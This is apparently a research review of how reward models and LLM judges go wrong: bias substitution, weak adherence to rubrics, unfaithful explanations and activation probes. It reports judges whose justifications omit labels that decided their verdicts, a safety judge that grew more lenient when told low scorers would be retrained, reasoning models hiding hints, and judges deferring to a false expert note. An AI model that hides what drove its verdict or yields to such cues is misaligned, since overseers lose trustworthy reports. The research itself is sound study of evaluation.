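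It learns edits for several attributes and chooses among them for each new dataset, based on how strongly the scores depend on each attribute and how much each edit changes them. Averaged over five reward models, accuracy rose by 8.3 percentage points on RM-Bench-Hard, 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench and 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict, where it went from 32.8% to 50.8%. Style and human preference conflict in the Arena-StyleConflict pairs, so the edited models were no longer systematically misled by style, but they did no better than guessing.

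The best edit varied between reward models and datasets. Always applying the sycophancy edit raised accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict by 5.0 points, while choosing one edit for each dataset raised it by 15.7. Fein and colleagues similarly found that simple linear edits work on some biases but not others.

### When one bias replaces another

A reward model with less bias may still train a worse policy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token in the answer. The table compares training without the penalty to training with the largest penalty.

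| Measure | No length penalty | Largest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less factually accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the penalty a success. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor factual accuracy, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. One likely reason is that a policy can shorten its answers by leaving out caveats.

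Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule it out. The same reward model, with the same correction and test results, can improve one starting policy and introduce a new bias in another. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

Suppose a reward model gives one point per unit of length and one per unit of confidence, and a developer removes the reward for length. Suppose also that length and confidence are normally distributed in the starting policy's answers, each with a variance of 1, and that the penalty for drifting from that policy has a coefficient of 1. The best policy raises average confidence by 1 plus the correlation between length and confidence under the original reward, and by 1 under the corrected reward.

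| Correlation in the starting policy's answers | Rise in confidence, original reward | Rise in confidence, corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| +0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

If shorter answers tend to be more confident, removing the reward for length doubles the rise in confidence, because that reward had been limiting it. Removing it reduces overconfidence if longer answers tend to be more confident. The reward model is the same in all three rows, so testing it on a fixed dataset gives identical results.

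Developers can detect substitution, where correcting one bias strengthens another, by using the corrected reward model to train a policy or to pick the best of many sampled answers, and then measuring other properties of the resulting answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two or more starting policies. None of the 30 published studies they surveyed reported enough to show that a correction had removed one bias without strengthening another.

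He and colleagues tested their retrained reward models only on benchmarks with fixed answers, so their results can't rule out substitution. Liu and colleagues trained each of two policies with both the original and the edited RM-Mistral-7B. The average answer from Qwen3-4B grew from 274 to 331 words with the original reward model, but only to 285 with the edited one. For both policies, the edited reward model also led to less sycophancy, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers about as good or better. Those comparisons don't include confidence, which rose in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

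## Do verdicts follow the written rubric?

Rewriting an answer can show what a grader rewards, but not whether the grader was told to reward it. Researchers can check this for an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with the rubric in its prompt. When people reject a verdict, the judge may have departed from the rubric, the rubric may misstate what they wanted, or the rubric may be too incomplete to settle the case.

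### Five criteria without priorities

In an early experiment in *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) gave LLM judges five criteria without saying which mattered more. The judges compared chat models' answers with a baseline model's on the 500 questions of the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark, giving a preference on each criterion and one overall. The table shows how closely a chat model's score on each criterion tracked its overall score, averaged over four judges.

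| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The researchers also introduced one type of flaw at a time into the top-scoring model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. A sarcastic tone cut the model's score by 96% and extreme brevity cut it by 63%, but changing one important fact cut it by only 13%. The comparison is uneven because the sarcasm ran through the whole answer, while the error was a single change that the judge may not have detected.

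The correlation for style is also less impressive than it looks, because it compares whole models rather than single verdicts. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) used the same benchmark to test how well the judge's own five criterion scores predict its overall verdicts. They call the share of variance that the scores explain "schematic adherence". For GPT-4o-mini, the scores explained 74% of the variance in single verdicts. After the benchmark's usual conversion of verdicts into Elo-style ratings of whole models, the scores explained practically all of the variance. The conversion hides other influences on individual verdicts, and something similar probably inflated the 2024 correlations.

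Other judges had lower adherence. The criterion scores left 45% of the variance unexplained for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 52% to 61% for QwQ-32B and 71% to 91% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) treats the unexplained variance as implicit bias, but some of it could be random. The 2025 study also recorded "no preference" whenever it couldn't extract a verdict from the judge's output, which adds noise.

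High adherence doesn't prove that a judge followed the rubric either, because it could come from a halo effect, in which the judge's general liking for an answer influences its scores on individual criteria. A halo effect would also explain why the scores on most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. "Style" may have tracked the overall score so closely because it is vague enough to reflect that general liking.

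The broader conclusion from 2024, that judges supply their own weights when the prompt gives none, has held up better. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues) found that even naming the important attributes doesn't directly set how much weight a judge gives them. But a judge's weights can be called wrong only if the rubric implies correct ones, and many rubrics don't.

### Rubrics that don't determine a winner

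*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and compares them, while Answer B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four criteria but no weights, so the table adds two possible weightings consistent with it.

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | One weighting | Another weighting |
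|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one weighting and loses by the same margin under the other, so a judge could mark all four criteria correctly and still be unable to name a winner from the rubric.

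Pan and colleagues count a verdict as supported by the rubric only if every permitted weighting gives the same winner. To check this, let x be +1 for each criterion on which A is better, −1 for each on which B is better and 0 for each tie. The weights w are zero or more and add up to 1. A's lead then lies in this interval:

[minimum of Σ wₖxₖ, maximum of Σ wₖxₖ], over all permitted weights w

The rubric supports A if the whole interval is above zero and B if the whole interval is below zero. In the travel example, the two weightings give A leads of +0.40 and −0.40, so the rubric supports neither answer. Suppose the rubric's writers add that the first two criteria together must carry at least 60% of the weight. A's lead is then at least 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so A wins under every weighting that is still permitted.

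If a rubric requires only that every criterion has some positive weight, it determines a winner only when one answer Pareto-dominates the other, meaning it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. In HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared chatbots on four criteria, one chatbot dominated the other in 78% of 30,425 comparisons. In the rest, the criteria conflicted or the chatbots tied on all four.

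Explicit weights, like those in the bicarbonate rubric, avoid this problem whenever the totals differ. But a rubric can also leave out what a criterion requires. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an essay from the Thai bar exam that didn't name a legal citation. Three human examiners and three LLM judges all noticed the omission. One examiner read the marking rules strictly, the other two put the essay in an upper band, and the LLM judges put it in a middle band. The rules didn't cover this case, so all these marks were consistent with them. An LLM judge's measured accuracy would depend on which examiner the researchers treated as correct.

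### What judges do when criteria conflict

A judge that faces a conflict can decline to name a winner, or it can name one and state the trade-off it used. Pan and colleagues call it "silent value completion" when a judge names a winner without the rubric's support and without stating the trade-off. The term describes only the judge's output, not its internal reasoning.

TradeoffBench measures how often this happens on simple generated tasks, such as asking whether 66 or 11 is larger. Software can check all five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In one pair, both answers are correct, but A goes over the word limit and B leaves out a required fact.

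In the main test, the judges received a list showing which answer was better on each criterion instead of the answers themselves, along with a rule for combining the results. The rule allowed a winner only if no criterion favoured the other answer. If the criteria conflicted, the judge had to reply that the result was undetermined. The prompt explicitly banned weights, priorities and majority voting.

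Six open-weight models correctly judged every pair that had no conflict, without reasoning before the verdict. But in the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they wrongly named a winner in anywhere from 119 cases (9%, Mistral-Small-24B) to 1,091 (81%, GLM-4-9B). The prompt contained the ratings and the rule, so these errors are departures from the instructions.

Position bias caused many of the errors. When Pan and colleagues swapped A and B, only 577 of the 2,233 unsupported choices still went to the same answer. GLM-4-9B picked the answer labelled A in both orders for 766 pairs. But all 577 consistent choices went to the answer that won more criteria, even though the prompt had banned deciding by majority. None of the 577 came from the 518 conflicts where both answers won the same number of criteria.

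Other rules also fit some of these choices. For example, all 62 of OLMo-Hybrid-7B's stable choices match both the majority rule and the first criterion on the list. No single position on the list matches more than 441 of the 577 choices, so the majority rule is the best common description, but some models may have reached their verdicts another way.

Reasoning nearly eliminated the errors. Pan and colleagues ran three models on every possible combination of five ratings, in three formats. The models wrongly named a winner in 2,075 of 9,720 conflict judgments with reasoning off, and in 2 with it on. With reasoning on, they also judged every pair without a conflict correctly, so they weren't declining to choose every time.

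Judges normally have to read the answers too, which made the task harder for the smaller models. With the same rule and reasoning on, Qwen3-8B wrongly named a winner in 84 of 400 conflict judgments and Qwen3.8-27B in 31. GPT-6.1-sol, a stronger model, made no such errors.

Most rubrics have no rule for conflicts, though. When Pan and colleagues removed the rule, asked for an overall assessment and allowed an explanation, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 176 of the same 400 cases and declared the result undetermined, which the prompt allowed, in 220. In 119 of those 176 cases, or 29.8% of the 400, it didn't state the trade-off behind its choice. The output format also changed, so the missing rule may not account for the whole difference.

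The pattern of its choices suggests that it often counted criteria:

| Criteria won by each answer | Cases | Share in which GPT-6.1-sol named a winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 148 | 5% |
| 2 and 2 | 24 | 8% |
| 2 and 1 | 156 | 66% |
| 3 and 2 | 6 | 83% |
| 3 and 1 | 42 | 83% |
| 4 and 1 | 24 | 96% |

In the last four rows, whenever the judge picked a winner, it picked the answer that won more criteria. Counting criteria is a reasonable default, and this prompt didn't forbid it, but it means that how a rubric divides up quality can affect who wins. If the rubric's writers split completeness into two items and leave correctness as one, a judge that counts items gives completeness twice the weight of correctness, even if the writers didn't intend that.

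These tasks are artificial, and Pan and colleagues chose the share of conflicts, so the percentages don't show how often a judge makes unsupported choices in ordinary use. The problem is probably harder to see with a more typical prompt. When asked only which answer was better overall, with ties allowed, the six open-weight judges named a winner in at least 96% of a subset of the conflicts. They had to reply with the verdict alone, so a reader couldn't have known from it that the rubric hadn't settled the question.

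### Predicting verdicts without the answer

If a judge bases its verdict on whether an answer meets a criterion, it should need to see the answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a small LLM judge, Qwen2.5-7B, mark whether answers to medical questions from HealthBench met individual criteria. They then trained classifiers to predict those marks from the text of the criterion, without the question or the answer.

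The classifiers reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80 to 0.88. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on passes and the accuracy on fails, so always guessing the more common mark would score 0.50. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because guessing this way would be right 76% to 89% of the time.

This result doesn't show that the judge ignored the answers. Some criteria are much harder to meet than others, and even a perfect judge would fail most answers on a criterion that requires an exact drug and dose. A classifier could therefore predict a perfect judge's marks fairly well by learning which criteria are hard to meet.

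Bagaria and colleagues therefore kept the criterion fixed and changed the answer. A language model wrote one answer to satisfy the criterion and another to violate it, and the researchers inspected the pairs. The judge passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In 17.8% it did the opposite, and in the rest it gave both answers the same mark. Difficulty can't explain this, because both answers in a pair were judged against the same criterion. Some answers may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, but the judge seems to have been unreliable even when the criterion was explicit.

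They also kept the answer fixed and reversed the criterion. The judge changed its mark as expected for 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% from another. This test is harder to interpret because an answer can fail both versions. If a criterion requires advice to see a doctor and its reverse requires advice not to, an answer that never mentions doctors meets neither. The judge failed the answer on both versions in 82% of cases for the first model and 65% for the second, and some of those marks may have been correct.

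Changing the numbers in a rubric without changing its meaning is a cleaner test. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of the levels on a rating scale but kept each level's definition. A judge that follows the definitions should give the same ratings once they are converted back to the original numbering, apart from its usual run-to-run variation. Many judges' ratings changed by more than that variation. GPT-4o-mini had the largest drop in agreement on three benchmarks. A judge may tend to give higher numbers to better answers even when the rubric defines 1 as the best.

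Instructions affect verdicts, but the choice of judge can matter more. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models check whether answers to 600 questions were accurate. Detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, while switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. Overall accuracy rarely changed much, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could miss a large change in the judge's strictness.

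### Literal judges and unwritten conventions

A judge can also disagree with people because it follows the rubric more literally than they do. Experienced raters may share unwritten conventions, such as how good an essay has to be for the top mark. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, suggest this as one explanation for a pattern they found in three recent LLM judges and in Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted rating rather than text.

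They compared these graders with human raters on seven datasets that use ordered rating levels. On all seven, the graders agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On six, all four gave lower average ratings than people did. The gap was largest for ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners, rated from 1 to 5 on traits such as grammar and vocabulary. Human raters gave a 4 or 5 in 36.3% of their ratings, while none of the three LLM judges did so in more than 4.2%.

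The graders still ranked the essays in roughly the same order as people's overall scores did. Jev's main error was placing essays too low on the scale. Raising all its ratings by one level increased its exact matches with the human labels from 13.4% to 50.4%, about the rate at which two human raters matched each other.

The grammar scale shows how this could happen. Its top level is labeled "native-like", which a literal reader would rarely give to a learner's essay. Raters who regularly mark such essays may use the top levels for work that is very good for a learner. If so, telling the judge to follow the rubric more closely would make its ratings less like theirs.

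A criterion for chatbot conversations has a similar gap. It covers whether the system "is able to recover from errors that it makes", but doesn't specify how to rate a system that made none. Human raters could mark it as not applicable, and did so in 23% of their ratings. Jev also declined to rate most of these conversations. It answered "No" for the remaining eight, and the human labels disagreed every time. Eight cases are very few, but the wording is clearly ambiguous.

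The evidence for unwritten conventions is suggestive at best. Rao and Callison-Burch proposed this explanation after examining the graders' errors, and they note that shared training data or a reluctance to give top marks could produce the same pattern. The graders also read rubrics the researchers had adapted, while the raters had each dataset's original instructions, so some of the "unwritten" conventions may have been written in instructions the graders never saw.

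Another classifier, Perplexity's Decider, is the strongest counterexample. Given the same text, one version matched the ELLIPSE labels exactly 51.0% of the time, almost as often as human raters matched each other (51.4%). It could apparently use the scale like a human rater without being told how. It may have learned how people use rating scales from the hundreds of thousands of labelled examples from other tasks in its training data, but Rao and Callison-Burch regard the result as unexplained.

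They propose giving the judges sample essays for each level, or giving the same rubric to people with no training in marking. If untrained people also gave low ratings, the rubric's wording would be the likely cause. If they rated like the experienced raters, the judges would more likely be the cause.

### Finding out which fault it is

The three faults need different tests and different repairs:

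| Fault | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The judge departs from the rubric | Give it correct ratings on each criterion and see whether it combines them as instructed; change the answer and see whether its ratings follow | Combine the ratings in software, turn on reasoning or use a stronger judge |
| The rubric is incomplete | Check whether every permitted weighting gives the same winner, and whether careful readers put the same answer in different bands | Add weights, priorities or missing rules, or accept "undetermined" as a verdict |
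| The rubric misstates what people wanted | Have people apply it carefully, then compare the results with their own overall preferences | Rewrite the criteria or add examples |

Pan and colleagues ran a test similar to the last one on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people rated each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also gave an overall preference. They applied the Pareto rule to each person's own ratings. In 2,707 cases where the rule produced a winner and the person had a clear preference, the person preferred the other answer only 0.6% of the time. The three criteria therefore very rarely contradicted these people's overall preferences, at least when the criteria didn't conflict with each other.

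When the researchers replaced each person's ratings with the average of the other three people's ratings, disagreement in the same cases rose to 28.8%. The criteria and the rule stayed the same, so the increase came from people rating the same answers differently. An LLM judge that applies a rubric perfectly by one person's standards could disagree with another person just as often.

LLM judges' ratings cause the same kind of disagreement. For 23 MultiPref pairs, all four people agreed that the criteria conflicted, so the Pareto rule supports no winner. GPT-6.1-sol, with that rule in its prompt, still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments. Each time, its own ratings on the three criteria showed no conflict, so it had followed the rule. Better instructions about trade-offs wouldn't change those verdicts. Its developers would have to find out whether it had misread the answers or understood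 the criteria differently.

Software that combines the ratings can guarantee that the verdict follows from them, but people may still disagree with it. On a larger set of MultiPref pairs, Qwen3-8B broke the Pareto rule in 7 of 1,399 judgments by naming a winner even though its own ratings conflicted. The software changed all seven verdicts to "undetermined". In five of those cases the human rater had a clear preference, and Qwen3-8B's original verdict had matched that preference in two of them.

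## Do a judge's explanations name what moved its verdict?

An LLM judge usually gives a reason with its verdict, and developers often read those reasons to check its work. This helps only if the reasons are faithful, meaning that they reflect what produced the verdict. To test this, several researchers give each answer a label that shouldn't matter, such as the year of writing, and then swap the labels. They leave the answers themselves unchanged, because rewriting one may change its quality and so justify a different verdict. If swapping the labels changes the verdict, a faithful explanation would mention them.

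### Two rates

The verdict shift rate measures how far the labels move the verdicts. The judge sees each pair of answers twice, in the same order but with the labels swapped. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of written justifications that mention the label. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in which one answer is labelled new and the other old:

| Judge's choices in the two runs | Pairs | Justifications that mention the date |
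|---|---|---|
| The first answer both times | 40 | 2 of 80 |
| The second answer both times | 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Whichever answer is labelled new | 22 | 6 of 44 |
| Whichever answer is labelled old | 8 | 2 of 16 |

The judge picks the first answer in 62 pairs when it is labelled new (40 + 22) and in 48 when it is labelled old (40 + 8). The verdict shift rate is the difference, 14 percentage points in favour of answers labelled new. The cue acknowledgment rate is 10 out of 200, or 5%.

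The two papers that use these rates describe the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip, which would be 30% here, but they calculate the net difference. A judge could therefore react strongly to a label and still have a verdict shift rate near zero, if it reacted in opposite directions on different questions.

The acknowledgment rate is also easy to misread, because most justifications accompany verdicts that the label didn't affect. In each of the 30 pairs that flipped, one of the two verdicts must differ from the verdict without labels. A judge that mentioned the date whenever the label changed its verdict, and only then, would have an acknowledgment rate of just 15%.

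Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) use a stricter measure in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They look only at cases where changing an attribute flipped the decision, and count a mention only if the model uses the attribute to justify its decision. They studied decisions about applicants, not LLM judges. In one test, mentioning a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, and the model cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

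### Dates and sources

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5, a dataset of Reddit answers, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. The table shows the verdict shifts in percentage points.

| Preference | GPT-4o, explanations | Gemini, explanations | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, stories |
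|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in 2025 over 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Human over LLM | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Human over unknown source | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |

The justifications cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness, and none mentioned a label. GPT-4o's 30-point shift means the dates must have decided at least 30 of its 200 verdicts on the explanations, so some of its justifications left out a decisive factor.

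The smaller shifts are weak evidence of bias. Gemini's 4-point shift on story dates could come from just four changed verdicts. Even if all four favoured the newer label, a split that one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight.

The labels may also have some relevance. A judge that can't check a scientific explanation might reasonably rate it lower if it dates from 1950. But the date would then be a reason for the verdict, and a reader would want to know about it.

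People respond to such labels too. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked 556 people and 13 language models which of two passages better matched a literary style. One passage was by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in translation, and the other was by GPT-4. The models chose GPT-4's passage 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped labels. The difference between correct and swapped labels was 34.3 points for the models and 13.7 points for people.

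### More judges and more labels

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. It reports average shifts of about 23 points on the stories and 18 on the explanations. The table shows the story results for four of the judges. A positive shift favours the first label in the row, and the acknowledgment rate is in brackets.

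| Labels | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or old text | 16 (0%) | 9 (1%) | 71 (0%) | 14 (0%) |
| Human or LLM | 16 (0%) | 7 (0%) | 25 (0%) | 11 (0%) |
| Educated or uneducated author | 8 (1.5%) | 19 (3%) | 65 (1.5%) | 46 (5.5%) |
| Old or young author | 8 (0%) | 7 (0%) | 29 (0%) | 15 (0%) |
| Male or female author | −2 (0%) | 1 (0%) | −6 (0%) | −2 (0%) |
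| Black or White author | 0 (0%) | 3 (0%) | 4 (0%) | 8 (0%) |

Some judges mentioned the labels in their justifications. On the explanations, Gemma-3-27B mentioned education in 58% of its justifications and Qwen3-235B in 76%. They mentioned dates in 46% and 57%, respectively, yet the dates shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points, so mentioning a label didn't stop them from relying on it. Both mentioned labels much less on the stories, where Qwen's preference for educated authors reached 74 points but it mentioned education in only 13% of its justifications. No judge mentioned age on the stories, and the highest rate on the explanations was 8%.

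Gender had no systematic effect. The shifts ranged from −6 to +4 points, no judge had a preference that held across both datasets, and no justification mentioned gender. This is good evidence against a large, consistent bias on these tasks, but 100 pairs are too few to rule out a small one. Arcuschin and colleagues tested 1,336 job applications and found that several models favoured female candidates by about three to five points and rarely cited gender as a reason.

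Ethnicity had little effect on verdicts either, but two judges often mentioned it. On the explanations, Gemma mentioned it in 25% of justifications and Qwen in 46%, while their verdicts shifted by 0 and −3 points, respectively. A mention is therefore weak evidence that a label affected the verdict.

### When the explanation changes but the verdict doesn't

A label could also change a judge's reasons without changing its verdict or appearing in the explanation. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, set out a causal framework that covers this case. If X is the texts and C is the labels, a judge is cue-invariant when both of these hold:

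P(verdict | X, C) = P(verdict | X)

E[φ(explanation) | X, C] = E[φ(explanation) | X]

Here φ is any measurable property of the explanation, such as how closely it resembles a description of the label. The first condition is that the labels must not change the verdicts, and the second is that they must not change the explanations, on average. A judge could meet both conditions and still give unfaithful explanations, so the framework can reveal a problem but can't certify that a judge's explanations are faithful.

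Tapwal and colleagues tested five small open judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on pairs of summaries. In most tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. There were five conditions:

1. The summaries have no labels.
2. The first summary is labelled as an LLM's and the second as a traditional system's.
3. The labels are swapped.
4. The summaries carry official-looking badges that contain no useful information.
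5. The judge decides with the swapped labels, then sees the original ones and can revise its verdict.

Without labels, the judges chose the first summary in 46% to 55% of pairs. When the first summary was labelled as an LLM's, they chose it in 75% to 100%. Swapping the labels should have reversed this preference if the judges were following them, but they still chose the first summary in 75% to 100% of pairs. Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B chose it every time with either labelling. The paper describes this in its main text as almost no movement towards misleading labels, and in its appendix as strong anchoring. Adding labels clearly changed the verdicts, but it isn't clear that the judges were responding to the labels' content.

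In another test, the two summaries were identical and only the labels differed. The judges called at least 97.6% of these pairs ties, so the labels almost never created a preference between identical texts.

The evidence on explanations is harder to interpret. When labels left the verdict unchanged, the new explanation differed from the old one by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The formula is (1 − cosine similarity) / 2, which gives about 0.5 for unrelated texts. The two explanations would therefore be less alike than unrelated texts, which seems implausible for comments on the same summaries.

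On a second measure, the explanation was closer to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the other label in about 43% of cases for Mistral and at most 10% for three of the judges. The labels may well have changed the wording, but these figures don't establish that the judges adapted their reasons to suit the labels.

Tapwal and colleagues also had the judge quote evidence for each criterion before it scored the summaries, and did not let it revise the evidence later. When the original labels replaced the swapped ones, these judges changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts, compared with 76% to 85% for judges that gave a verdict directly. Listing the criteria without quoting evidence made almost no difference.

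Much of the improvement comes from ties. Judges that quoted evidence first called 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs ties, while judges that gave a verdict directly never did. The tie verdicts are probably right for these summaries, since two people each called more than 90 of 100 sampled pairs ties. But the improvement doesn't show that the procedure would protect a judge when one summary is clearly better. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

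### What an omission shows

Suppose a judge would rate two stories about equally, but a "human" label on the first leads it to prefer that one. It explains that the first story has a better ending. If the ending did count in the story's favour, the explanation gives a real reason but leaves out the label.

If swapping the labels makes the judge choose the second story, we can compare its two explanations. Both could be true if it now praises the second story's dialogue, but at least one is wrong if it now says that the second story has the better ending. Counting mentions of the label wouldn't distinguish these cases. Haverals and Martin report that evaluators praised or criticised the same features depending on the author label, which is better evidence of invented reasons than an explanation failing to mention the label.

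Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that many omissions occur because explanations are incomplete. They gave models questions with a misleading hint and sampled many answers in which the model followed it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. When the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, extra samples made little difference. Incompleteness therefore seems to explain some omissions but not all. These models were answering questions, and judges might behave differently.

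The instructions in the two label studies also discourage judges from mentioning the labels. Under the published prompt, the judge chooses the better response, "considering correctness and clarity", and then briefly explains why it is better. The year 1950 doesn't explain why a text is clear, so a judge following these instructions has good reason to leave it out. The required format also puts the choice before the explanation, so the explanation couldn't have influenced the verdict. A fairer test of honesty would have the judge list everything that affected its choice, including information about the author.

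The cause of the omission makes little difference to a developer, though. A justification that praises an answer's clarity is no evidence that the judge ignored the answer's label, so removing such labels from the prompt is safer than checking whether the explanations mention them.

### Judges that reason before deciding

Newer judges often write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and a label might appear there even if the final justification omits it. No published study seems to have tested the date and author labels on the leading reasoning models of 2026 and counted how often the labels appear in their reasoning.

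The closest test used an older model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had it judge whether answers were safe, and added a sentence about the consequences of the scores, for example that low-scoring models would be retrained. With that sentence, the judge marked answers unsafe 2 to 3 percentage points less often on average on two safety benchmarks. A keyword search of 4,560 reasoning traces found no mention of the consequences.

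That zero is suspicious because the keywords included ordinary words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which should turn up at least occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. The search may have failed, so the result is weak evidence that the judge concealed anything.

Reasoning models that follow a hint often don't mention it in their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open reasoning models followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of these cases, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. If LLM judges behave similarly, their short justifications would often omit influences that appear in their reasoning.

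The measured acknowledgment rate also depends on the counting method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 reasoning traces and got rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The gap was widest when the hint was a user's or expert's opinion. One method counted 97.3% of those traces as acknowledging the hint, while a stricter method that required the hint to be a reason for the answer counted 53.9%.

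Some recent judges state the correct conclusion and then give the opposite verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that could run code and query databases to check another agent's work. They added a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. With the note, judges reversed up to 40% of the verdicts they had gotten right without it. Three language models classified these failures. In 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's, the judge had investigated, stated the correct conclusion and then sided with the note.

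A reader of the full record could notice that kind of reversal more easily than if the justification only praised clarity. But an expert's verdict is also more relevant than an author's age, and Brown and colleagues don't report how often the judges cited the note as their reason. When Sonnet 4.6 was told not to defer to earlier reviews, the note overturned 5% of its correct verdicts instead of 18%, and corrected 12% of its wrong ones instead of 30%.

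## What a judge's internal activations add

A judge's written explanation can leave out whatever decided its verdict, so some researchers instead study the judge's activations, the numbers a language model computes as it reads a prompt. Each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token and passes it on, and the last layer's list determines the next token. Anyone with the model's weights can record these lists, and most studies of judges use the ones from just before the verdict.

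### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. To test whether they contain information about the quality of answers, a researcher runs the judge on pairs of answers with known human preferences and fits a logistic regression:

P(people prefer A) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations. Training changes only w and b, not the judge's own weights. If the probe predicts human preferences on new pairs, the activations contain information about those preferences. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful classifier could learn to judge the answers itself.

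Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, studied 64 open-weight graders, including nine reward models, and trained probes on 50 of the LLM judges for their main tests. The hardest test was the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, in which the answer that looks better is worse. The researchers ran each judge on every pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results to cancel position bias. The verdicts matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while the probes matched them 84.6% of the time.

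The table shows all eight benchmarks. The second column gives the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the lengths of the answers.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Judges' verdicts | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy | 77% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
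| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on human labels from the same benchmark and the judges were not. In a smaller experiment with four judges and 256 labels per benchmark, a simpler probe raised accuracy on LLMBar from 43.7% to 77.4%, and lightly fine-tuning the judges on the same labels raised it to 88.1%. Some of the probes' gain therefore comes from having labels.

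Probes can also serve as graders. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained five probes on a frozen reward model to reproduce rubric scores from two stronger models. The probes therefore show what the stronger models reward rather than what the frozen model rewards.

### Controlling for surface features

Always choosing the shorter answer would score 79.9% on LLMBar, as the length column shows, so a probe could do well there by reading length from the activations.

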